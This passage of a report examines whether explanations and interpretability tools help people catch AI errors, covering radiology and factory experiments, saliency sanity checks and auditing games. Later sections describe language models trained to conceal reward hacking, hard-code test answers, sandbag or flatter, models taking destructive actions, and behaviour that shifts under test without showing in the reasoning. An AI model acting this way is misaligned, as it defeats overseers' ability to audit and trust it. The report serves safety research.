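The same researchers ran a similar experiment with 113 US radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on X-rays with and without lesions, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted more of the AI's correct outputs (82.1%, compared with 72.4% without heatmaps) but overruled fewer of its wrong ones (50.8%, compared with 57.7%).

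Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heatmaps helped mainly by reducing false alarms. But that figure combines lesions the AI had detected with lesions it had missed, so it doesn't show whether the heatmaps made radiologists worse at finding the ones the AI missed.

The table gives approximate values of d′ and c for these experiments, calculated from each group's average rates. The first figure in each cell is for people without the explanation and the second for people with it.

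| Experiment | Wrong outputs overridden | Sound outputs overridden | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, heatmaps | 86.4% → 96.9% | 6.5% → 1.4% | 2.61 → 4.06 | 0.21 → 0.17 |
| Chest X-rays, heatmaps | 57.7% → 50.8% | 27.6% → 17.9% | 0.79 → 0.94 | 0.20 → 0.45 |
| Used cars, written explanations | 40.0% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 25.4% | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.49 |
| Used cars, separate assessments | 41.9% → 35.8% | 30.2% → 25.3% | 0.31 → 0.30 | 0.36 → 0.51 |

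Only the factory workers became much better at telling failures from sound outputs. The radiologists became slightly better at this, as measured by d′, but the larger change was that they needed more evidence before overruling the AI.

Neither heatmap experiment included many AI failures. The AI's published accuracy implies that it missed two of the 28 defective boards and wrongly flagged three of the 172 sound ones. On the X-rays, it missed two of seven lesions and wrongly flagged three of 43 clear images. Each participant therefore judged only about five wrong outputs, so the results could depend heavily on what those errors looked like.

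### What a heatmap can and cannot reveal

A heatmap is most useful when the AI has responded to the wrong part of the image. Imagine again a bleed detector that has learned to respond to the label one trauma centre's scanner prints on its images. Suppose it flags 100 scans, 20 of which contain no blood. The heatmap is brightest over the label on 18 of those 20 scans, but on only four of the 80 that do show a bleed. A radiologist who challenged every flag where the heatmap was brightest over the label would catch 90% of the false flags and wrongly challenge 5% of the genuine ones, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.9.

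Now suppose that the 20 false flags come from calcium deposits, as many probably did at the Danish hospital. The detector responds to a small bright spot of calcium in the brain as it would to blood, and the heatmap is brightest over the spot on all 100 scans. The heatmap shows which part of the scan led to the flag, but not whether the spot is calcium or blood, so its d′ as a cue to failure is zero. It could still help by directing the radiologist's eye to the spot, but so could a plain box around the suspected bleed.

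A missed bleed is even harder to catch. If the tool draws a heatmap only when the program flags a scan, the radiologist gets no explanation for an unflagged scan.

Both examples assume that the heatmap accurately shows what the program used, which not every tool does. Even an accurate heatmap helps only a supervisor who notices what it reveals and understands what that means. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians do. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

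Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with heatmaps. Models deliberately given a systematic bias lowered accuracy to 61.7%, or 63.9% with heatmaps. The heatmaps' gain of about two points with the biased models was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may therefore have helped modestly, but they clearly did not bring accuracy back to its level without AI.

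The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says these heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The bright colours over the bones instead of the lungs were easy to see and gave clinicians a reason to distrust the diagnosis. But a clinician who did not know that models can take shortcuts might have thought the highlighted features were meaningful, or might not have looked closely.

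The factory worker's task is easier than the clinicians' was. If the heatmap highlights one corner of the board, the worker can compare that corner with the picture of a faultless board and see whether a component is missing, without understanding why the AI gave its score. The clinicians had no such picture, so they had to work out whether the highlighted feature was medically relevant and then diagnose the patient themselves.

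### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer using its explanation, or accept it without checking. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers, only if it makes checking noticeably easier than doing the task from scratch.

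On this account, many experiments found no benefit because their explanations saved people little or no effort. For example, someone answering a question about a text has to read the text, and reading an AI's explanation may take about as long. If the person then has to check the explanation against the text, it is tempting to accept the AI's answer unchecked.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers on harder mazes but made no difference on easy ones. Making the explanations easier to understand reduced overreliance further, as did paying more for correct answers. In the final study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the task was harder or the explanation was easier to use.

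People can check whether a maze route leads out by following it, so lower overreliance is less likely to mean only that they had become more suspicious of everything. The finding should transfer best to work where a supervisor can quickly settle a doubt with independent evidence, as participants could with the gauges in Skitka's flight simulation.

Difficult reasoning problems can also be easier to check than to solve. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people logic questions from the US law school admission test and a model that answered 60% of them correctly. Participants who saw only the model's predictions scored 48.5%, while those who also saw a language model's explanations scored 72.5%, better than the model alone. The group with explanations accepted 89.2% of the right predictions and answered correctly on 47.5% of the questions the model got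 wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2. Both rates were the highest among the four kinds of support tested, so greater trust or suspicion alone cannot explain the result.

Written explanations suit logic puzzles because the question contains everything the reader needs, so a careful reader can notice when a rationale relies on a premise that isn't there. But in the used-car experiment, an explanation might argue that high mileage makes the price excessive, and a buyer could confirm the mileage without learning whether the price was too high. Even on the logic questions, people failed to recover from more than half of the wrong predictions.

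Explanations that point to evidence may be safer than ones that summarise it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict or its level of certainty. Participants who saw these explanations did not rely on wrong advice more than those who saw none. Earlier studies had found that general summaries could mislead people. *Show me the evidence* suggests that evidence-focused explanations make flawed arguments easier to notice, but warns that selective quotation could also be highly persuasive.

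People may read the explanation instead of the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' eye movements as they considered an AI's suggested changes to a nursing rota. Explanations drew their gaze away from the rota, which they were supposed to use to make their decision. Participants liked having explanations, but they accepted about as many suggestions as before and were no more confident in their decisions.

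The layout of a tool therefore matters. A heatmap laid over the scan at least keeps the radiologist looking at the image, whereas a radiologist given a paragraph in a separate window could read it instead of examining the scan.

Expertise should also make checking easier, since a specialist can assess a reason that a beginner would have to research. The factory study allows a limited comparison. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the inspection task online with people who had no experience of the work, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 points for the factory workers. The difference may be small because comparing a highlighted spot with a reference picture requires little expertise. Interpreting a chest X-ray requires much more, and even practising radiologists overruled fewer wrong outputs when they had heatmaps.

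### Text, images and wrong explanations

In *Fool Me Once*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They saw 20 cases with each of four kinds of support: the AI's finding alone, a heatmap, a written rationale, or a heatmap and rationale together.

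Average accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but they responded differently to errors. When the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, participants with text alone were about six points more accurate than the other two groups. Text made people more likely to agree with the AI in either case, so its effect looks more like a change in criterion than an improvement in sensitivity.

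Three experienced radiologists had rated how medically accurate each explanation was, and an explanation's effect depended heavily on this rating. In one case, the AI wrongly reported a partly collapsed lung and gave a poor explanation, which helped participants notice the mistake. In another, it wrongly reported bleeding in the lungs but gave a convincing explanation, and participants were more likely to accept the error than with no explanation.

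Explanations help when right answers come with good explanations and wrong answers come with bad ones. In such cases, participants who saw both text and a heatmap were 6.3 points more accurate than those with no explanation. When the pattern was reversed, heatmaps made participants less accurate than having no explanation. A supervisor cannot know in advance which kind of case they are looking at. But before buying a tool, a hospital could ask specialists to rate its explanations for outputs already known to be right or wrong, and check whether the ratings differed between the two groups.

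Asking users which tool they like would be much less informative. Kayser and colleagues' participants tended to rank text first and heatmaps last. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Explanations also slowed participants down, from an average of 36 seconds per case without one to 40 with a heatmap and 43 with text.

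An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the AI's answer is correct. In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. One group worked alone, one received an AI's answers, and two received answers with either correct or incorrect explanations. People given incorrect explanations did worse on the task than the other two groups with AI support. The study looked only at cases where the AI's answer was correct, so it did not test whether explanations help people catch wrong answers.

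Participants then identified six more buildings without any help. Those who had seen correct explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 63.3% for those who had seen incorrect ones. Spitzer and colleagues interpret this as lasting damage to people's knowledge, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference was not significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.085), and the test took place in the same short session. People who had seen incorrect explanations also outscored those who had worked alone, who got 51.3%.

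The evidence of confusion was somewhat better when participants described the styles in their own words. Those who had seen incorrect explanations gave less accurate descriptions than those who had seen only the AI's answers. If the effect lasts, a trainee radiologist could learn to look for the wrong signs from a program that gives correct diagnoses but incorrect explanations, and would later find it harder to recognise the program's errors.

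### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If people accept an AI's answers because checking takes effort, an organisation can change the procedure to make them think first. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The supervisor might have to record a decision before the AI's answer appears, wait a set time for it, or ask to see it.

Buçinca and colleagues tested such methods in 2021. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that people in that experiment accepted fewer wrong AI answers than people who saw ordinary explanations, but they also accepted fewer right ones. This suggests that at least part of the effect came from greater suspicion of the AI. The participants also performed best under the procedures they liked and trusted least, so an employer that let its staff choose might get a less effective procedure.

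The most promising approach for radiologists is to read the scan before seeing the AI's result. The radiologist then has an independent opinion, and a disagreement is a reason to look again. This order also leaves a record of how often the radiologist was right without the AI, and how often seeing its result changed a right decision into a wrong one. An employer could use that record to identify radiologists who tend to defer too much to the AI.

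However, the procedure takes time and removes some of the reasons for using AI. A hospital that uses a program to move urgent scans to the front of the queue cannot easily hide from the radiologist which scans the program considers urgent. Someone reviewing thousands of outputs a day could not make an independent decision on each one first. A person assisting vehicles remotely may have only seconds to respond. In these jobs, an organisation might require an independent first decision only on a random sample of outputs, or on those where a mistake would do the most harm.

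According to Okoone, the researchers who ran the innovation experiment propose a lighter alternative, in which a system would present reasons both for accepting and for rejecting an entry instead of arguing only for its own recommendation. That could make people compare the arguments without the delay of a separate first decision. The researchers have not yet tested it, and two persuasive arguments might confuse a busy reviewer more than one would.

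### How far the results apply to real supervisors

Overall, the research offers little support for the idea that explanations generally improve supervision. Mishra and colleagues describe a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two performed better alone.

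Such averages combine very different tasks, so an average effect of zero could occur even if a tool improved error detection in factories and worsened it in hospitals. They also mostly measure overall performance, which does not distinguish sensitivity from criterion. Recent experiments increasingly report separately how people respond to right and wrong advice, but many still measure only overall accuracy, trust or overreliance.

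The quality of the medical studies is also uneven. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another, which the review calls the most rigorous, counterfactual explanations gave people more understanding, trust and satisfaction than two kinds of feature attribution. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust would be harmful if it extended to wrong outputs.

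Defenders of explanation tools object that many of the discouraging experiments tested laypeople. Senoner and colleagues argue that laypeople and simplified tasks give an unrealistic picture, because explanations are meant to let experts compare the AI's reasoning with their own knowledge. The objection is reasonable for the used-car and income experiments, where participants may have had little knowledge to apply. It is less convincing as a general defence, since Jabbour and colleagues tested practising clinicians, and the neurosurgeons also gained almost nothing from heatmaps.

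Unrealistically high error rates are a more serious problem. The AI was wrong on 25% of the used-car listings, 30% of the X-rays in Kayser and colleagues' study and 40% of the logic questions. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, half of the cases with AI used a biased model. People who see that many errors have good reason to examine explanations carefully, but a supervisor whose system fails once in 500 cases might soon stop reading them. The factory experiment came closest to normal conditions. Its AI was wrong on about 2.5% of the boards, although defective boards were still more common than usual.

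The experiments are also too short to show how supervisors' use of explanations changes with experience. Participants typically spent about 17 minutes on the used cars and 15 minutes on the buildings, and the factory workers had at most 35 minutes. Over several months, a radiologist might learn that a certain kind of heatmap often accompanies a false flag, provided someone reports back on which flags were false. Or they might get used to the heatmaps and ignore them, or rely on them and look less carefully at the scan.

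## Tests of explanation tools on models with known faults

Researchers can test an explanation tool by building a fault into a model on purpose. Because they know what the fault is, they can check whether the tool reveals it and whether someone using the tool then finds it. Experiments on people's decisions rarely separate these two questions. If a heatmap doesn't help a radiologist, the heatmap may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the radiologist could not interpret it.

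### How a planted-fault test works

Researchers could recreate the bleed detector described earlier, which responds to a scanner's label, by pasting a small label onto every training scan that shows a bleed and onto none of the others. After training the model, they would add the label to scans without bleeds and measure how often it reports one. If it nearly always does, the model has the intended fault. They could then give the model and a heatmap tool to an engineer who knows nothing about the label, and ask whether a hospital should use the model.

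A fair test also needs a model without the fault, to reveal false alarms, and some engineers who work without the tool, to check whether the fault is obvious from the model's answers alone.

When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what the model relied on and can check an explanation against it. Users' opinions of a tool can't replace this test, because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model relied on, so users can't tell whether a plausible explanation is true. However, the researchers choose the fault, and one that is easy to build may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

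### How software computes a heatmap

The simplest heatmap measures how sensitive the model's score is to each pixel. Let x be the scan, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and S(x) the model's bleed score. The heatmap is the gradient:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

This gives one number per pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The software runs the scan through the network to get the score, then works backwards layer by layer to calculate all the numbers in one pass. It often drops the minus signs, and it shows the largest numbers in the brightest colours.

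Suppose a toy model used only two pixels, x₁ in a suspicious spot and x₂ in the scanner's label, and computed S = 0.5x₁ + 3x₂. The gradient would be (0.5, 3), so the heatmap would be six times as strong over the label as over the spot, and an engineer could see that something was wrong.

In a real network, the gradient can miss an important pixel. Imagine a score that rises with a pixel's brightness until the brightness reaches 1 and then stays level. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, although the pixel produced the entire score. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradient along a path from a blank image, x̄, to the real one:

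E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5 and the pixel gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, its full contribution.

Other methods change the calculation. SmoothGrad averages the heatmaps of many slightly noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at a late layer of the network, which gives a coarser map of regions. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network.

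### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

A heatmap that explains a model should change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Second, they trained networks on data with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new images, so their heatmaps should have looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

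The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their heatmaps changed substantially when the researchers randomised the network's weights. Guided backpropagation and a combination of it with Grad-CAM failed, because their heatmaps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

Integrated gradients gave a more confusing result. When the signs of the values were included, the ranking of pixels soon bore no relation to the original ranking. But a person could still make out the photographed bird in the heatmap. The method multiplies the gradient by the image itself, so the object's outline remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

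When a hospital is choosing a product, a radiologist who sees a heatmap neatly trace a suspected bleed might conclude that the program examined the right area, even though the explanation tool would have drawn much the same picture for a broken program.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of the 2018 test depend on the images. When the pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct answer, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Many of the original pictures had one obvious object, so perhaps the methods had little else to highlight. Failing the 2018 test is therefore a reason for caution about a method, but it doesn't prove that the method is useless for every task.

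Passing the test is weak evidence too. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer kind of image classifier, designed to show how each patch of an image contributes to the answer. Its heatmaps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But the test shows only that the heatmaps depend on the model. They could still highlight the wrong patches, or highlight the right ones without helping anyone find a fault.

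### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted a shortcut in a model that distinguishes birds from dogs by training it on pictures that showed every bird against a sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The model then labeled 97% of pictures with no animal in them according to the background, sky as bird and bamboo as dog, so it had clearly learned to use the backgrounds.

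The heatmaps revealed this fault, and by one measure all 15 methods tested put most of their weight on the background, as the researchers expected. The methods did much worse with another fault, in which 10% of the training pictures had the wrong label. A mislabelled picture produced nearly the same heatmap whether the model had learned the wrong label or the right one. A model that has learned to label a particular bird as a dog may still rely on the part of the picture that shows the bird, so the problem is the same as with calcium deposits mistaken for blood.

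The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw each model's predictions and heatmaps and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it for sale. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that used the background as a shortcut. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most testers noticed that the shortcut model's heatmaps highlighted unexpected areas, but some recommended it anyway.

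The testers rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1 or 2, and nearly always because of its predictions. People seem not to need heatmaps when a fault shows in the answers. A tool has the most to add when a model relies on a shortcut, because the answers may still be correct, but in that case the testers were least sure what to do with the tool's evidence.

These heatmaps came from pictures that contained the shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when nobody knows which shortcut to look for. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding that feature to other images switched its answer to that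 class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

When an X-ray contained the tag, a faulty model's heatmap usually highlighted it, but the heatmaps of sound models highlighted it too. The researchers scored how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On hand X-rays, plain gradients scored 0.65 for faulty models and 0.56 for sound ones. On dog breeds, the scores were 0.71 for faulty models and 0.76 for sound ones. A highlighted tag would therefore have given an engineer almost no evidence of whether a model was faulty. The blur was much harder to detect than the tag, even for someone who knew about it.

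An engineer who examined only images without the tag would have been even worse off, since those images contained nothing suspicious to highlight. For three of the four methods, the heatmaps of faulty and sound models were only weakly similar on these images, which may reflect the fault. But an engineer rarely has a sound copy of a real model to compare it with, and two sound models trained separately might differ just as much.

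The researchers also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Besides heatmaps, the study included a concept test, which measures how much the model's answers depend on a feature the user has defined with example images, and a tool that finds the training images that most influenced an answer. The table shows the median rating on a scale from 1 (definitely would not recommend the model) to 5 (definitely would).

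| Tool | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, heatmaps and concept tests lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3 and left the sound one at 4. This looks like a small gain in sensitivity, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a company from selling the model. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test rejected the faulty model. With the concept test, the warning also lowered the sound model's rating by a point, so it may have worked partly by making people more suspicious of models in general.

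*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score that can compare every type of explanation on this task, and argues more optimistically that some types may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. The two positions can be reconciled, because an explanation can contain information about a fault that a statistical comparison detects but a person would overlook. An organisation could use such a comparison to choose a tool, but it would still have to test whether the tool helps its engineers find faults.

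### How researchers found the COVID-19 shortcuts

Accidental shortcuts like this are common enough to worry about. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) mention a hip fracture detector that, much like the invented bleed detector, relied on which type of scanner took the image.

The best-known success of explanation tools concerns models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used such tools to show that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington, researchers had recently put the models forward as potentially accurate diagnostic tools.

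According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, a team built a model representative of those in dozens of studies, made small variations on it, and audited hundreds of models on thousands of X-rays. The team first noticed that the models became less accurate on X-rays from new sources, which suggested that they relied on a shortcut. The team then looked for the shortcut and found that the models were using irrelevant features of the images, such as arrows.

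The team was therefore like the participants who had been warned, except that its warning came from its own accuracy test. A hospital could copy this cheaply by testing a new program on its own past patients before anyone looks at a heatmap. If accuracy is much lower than the provider reported, the heatmaps may help explain why. The provider can then remove the suspected feature from the training images and see whether accuracy recovers.

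### Auditing language models

A language model's fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. Researchers plant such a fault by training the model to show the tendency, and they usually also train the model not to admit to it. They then ask auditors who don't know what the tendency is to find it, a test they call an auditing game.

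*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which four teams of people audited a model. The model's objective was reward hacking, which means seeking high scores in training by means its developers did not intend, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective. People can therefore succeed at such an audit, but four teams are too few to estimate precisely how often they would, since the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%.

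Auditors' success can depend on how much access they have to the model. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers were unable to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests of their abilities. Games with people are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again.

Some auditors look inside the model with a sparse autoencoder. At each word, a language model holds its intermediate results as a list of several thousand numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret, because the model spreads each concept over many of them and uses each one for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the list as a sum of patterns:

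activity ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern from a very large dictionary and each f is its strength. Training pushes the autoencoder to reproduce the original numbers closely while keeping almost all the strengths at zero, so only a few patterns are active at any word. Researchers read the passages in which a pattern is most active and give it a label, such as "criticism of government", though the label is an interpretation and can be wrong. Auditors can then see which labelled patterns are active when the model answers an ordinary question, even if the answer doesn't mention the subject.

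To compare tools on many faults, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model whose weights are public. They taught each behaviour either through example conversations or through invented documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using a weaker and a stronger method, which made 56 models in all. An AI agent acted as the auditor. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An audit succeeded if any guess was right.

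An agent that could only chat with the model succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools used a helper model to write many varied prompts, sent these to the faulty model in unusual formats, and collected the results, without trying to explain the model. One tool had the faulty model continue raw text instead of answering a user, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had it write the user's next message, which raised the rate to 53.2%. The second tool helped the agent catch a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When writing the user's messages, this model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to check how the model treated them.

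Tools that examined the model's internals did worse. On the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On those with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than by chatting alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

A sparse autoencoder did help with one model, which had been trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. An agent that only chatted with the model missed this behaviour in 15 of 16 audits. With the autoencoder, the agent noticed active patterns for regulation and criticism of government, asked about specific AI laws, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16. With each of two of the prompting tools, it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16. The researchers had used this model and 11 others to develop their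 tools, so the result may overstate how well the autoencoder works.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can reveal useful evidence without helping the auditor. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed patterns for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was an excellent clue, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. Other tools misled the agent. A method intended to make models more honest caused them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

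AuditBench cannot be used to calculate how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in a sound model, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. An auditor whose reports were right 58% of the time with ten guesses would also send a developer looking for many faults that did not exist. Adding a few models without planted behaviours, and allowing the agent to report that it had found nothing, would make it possible to measure this false alarm rate.

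The planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves traces that researchers can read. But the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by late 2026 standards, and a more capable agent might make better use of the clues.

### What developers report finding before release

Developers now use some of these tools on models before release and describe the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with sparse autoencoders and two other interpretability methods as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

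Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In the June 2026 card, Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model recognised these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. This finding helps a system-level supervisor choose a remedy. Clearer instructions might help a model that misunderstood what it was allowed to do, but they would do less for one that already recognised the action as forbidden.

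*Section 4a*, a summary of part of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes similar results. When the model broke rules, researchers regularly found internal patterns associated with concealment and manipulation, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of either. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing, carried out by a team that included interpretability specialists, before its staff could use the model in tools that let it act on their behalf.

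These findings are harder to assess than results from planted-fault tests because nobody knows in advance what the model's faults are. If a pattern labelled "concealment" is active, the model may be concealing something, or the label may be too narrow and the pattern may also respond to, for example, any discussion of secrecy. Checking would involve suppressing the pattern to see whether the behaviour changes, and measuring how often it is active when the model does nothing wrong. The developer also chooses which findings about its own product to publish.

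In most of these examples, as with the COVID-19 models, the researchers had already seen something suspicious and used the tools to understand it. AuditBench set the harder task of finding an unknown fault, which may be one reason the same family of tools looks less impressive there.

### Whether reasoning text reveals what drove the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a supervisor can read it without special equipment. This text helps only if it includes what influenced the answer. Researchers can test this by planting an influence and checking whether it appears in the written reasoning.

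In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a model to have a harmless habit: it added type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data it handles, more often when a task looked like a test than when it looked like real work. They then regenerated parts of the model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of being tested. Someone who read only that reasoning would have found no sign of why the model still used type hints more often on the test-like tasks. The margin was 7.0%, and in a smaller model it was 65.3%.

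The information was still present inside the model. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal numbers into a single score, to recognise test-like situations in tasks unrelated to coding, then applied it to the coding tasks with the edited reasoning. Given one test-like case and one ordinary case, the probe would score the test-like case higher 81% of the time in the main model and 71% in the smaller one (d′ of roughly 1.2 and 0.8). This is clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

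The experiment shows that reasoning text can omit an influence on the model's behaviour, but not how often this happens naturally, because the researchers removed the mentions themselves. To estimate the frequency, they would have to plant many different influences, leave the reasoning text unedited and count how many of the influences appear in it. They would also have to count how often the text includes factors that made no difference, since a rationale that lists every possible cause would never omit the real one.

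*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of another Anthropic card, argues that this weakness affects published safety assessments. Evaluators who read a model's reasoning will miss anything the written reasoning omits. Many of the evaluators are also AI models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique claims that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

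### Who can use these tools

| Tool | What it requires | Most suitable users | Results on known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Access to the model's internals, or many reruns; knowledge of the task | Engineers comparing many images; front-line supervisors for single images | Often shows a visible shortcut, but may highlight the same feature in a sound model |
| Concept test | Access to internals; example images of a suspected feature | Engineers and auditors | Helped people reject a faulty model after a warning |
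| Automated prompting | Control over the format of prompts; time for many trials | Developers and auditors | Most successful tools in AuditBench |
| Sparse autoencoder or probe | Access to internals; specialist skill | Developers' research teams; auditors of models with public weights | Little average benefit from autoencoders in AuditBench; the probe was moderately accurate |
| Reasoning text | Access to the text; knowledge of the subject | Anyone | Can omit an influence on the model's behaviour |

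System-level supervisors achieved nearly all the successes. They can spend days on one model, compare thousands of cases and test new ideas as they arise. A radiologist with a patient waiting can't do any of this. Many hospitals couldn't either, because the provider of a commercial program may not give them access to its internals.

The most practical way to use these tools in everyday supervision is to have specialists find a fault and turn it into a warning about particular cases. If engineers established that a bleed detector responds to a scanner's label, the software could mark every flag on a scan with that label as unreliable, so radiologists would not have to interpret a heatmap.

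Such a warning would need to perform much better than most of the tools have. In the worked example, the system gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong. If a warning detected those failures as well as the better probe detected test-like tasks, and the hospital allowed it to flag 5% of sound outputs, it would catch about 7 of the 20 failures and raise 49 false alarms. Only one warning in eight would be right, and radiologists might soon ignore them all.

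Before relying on a warning, a hospital would therefore need to know its hit and false-alarm rates for the current version of the model.

Front-line supervisors can also make the specialists' tools more effective. Those tools work best when someone already suspects a particular fault, and the people who handle individual cases may be the first to suspect one. For example, a radiologist who cannot examine the model could still notice that several false flags came from the same scanner and tell an engineer which feature to test.

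## Accidents, deployed systems and surveys of supervisors

Evidence from real workplaces covers conditions that experiments leave out, such as boredom, long shifts and failures that may be months apart. But it seldom includes both the failures supervisors caught and the correct outputs they wrongly challenged, so it is more useful for explaining why supervision fails than for measuring how well it usually works.

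### The Uber crash in Tempe

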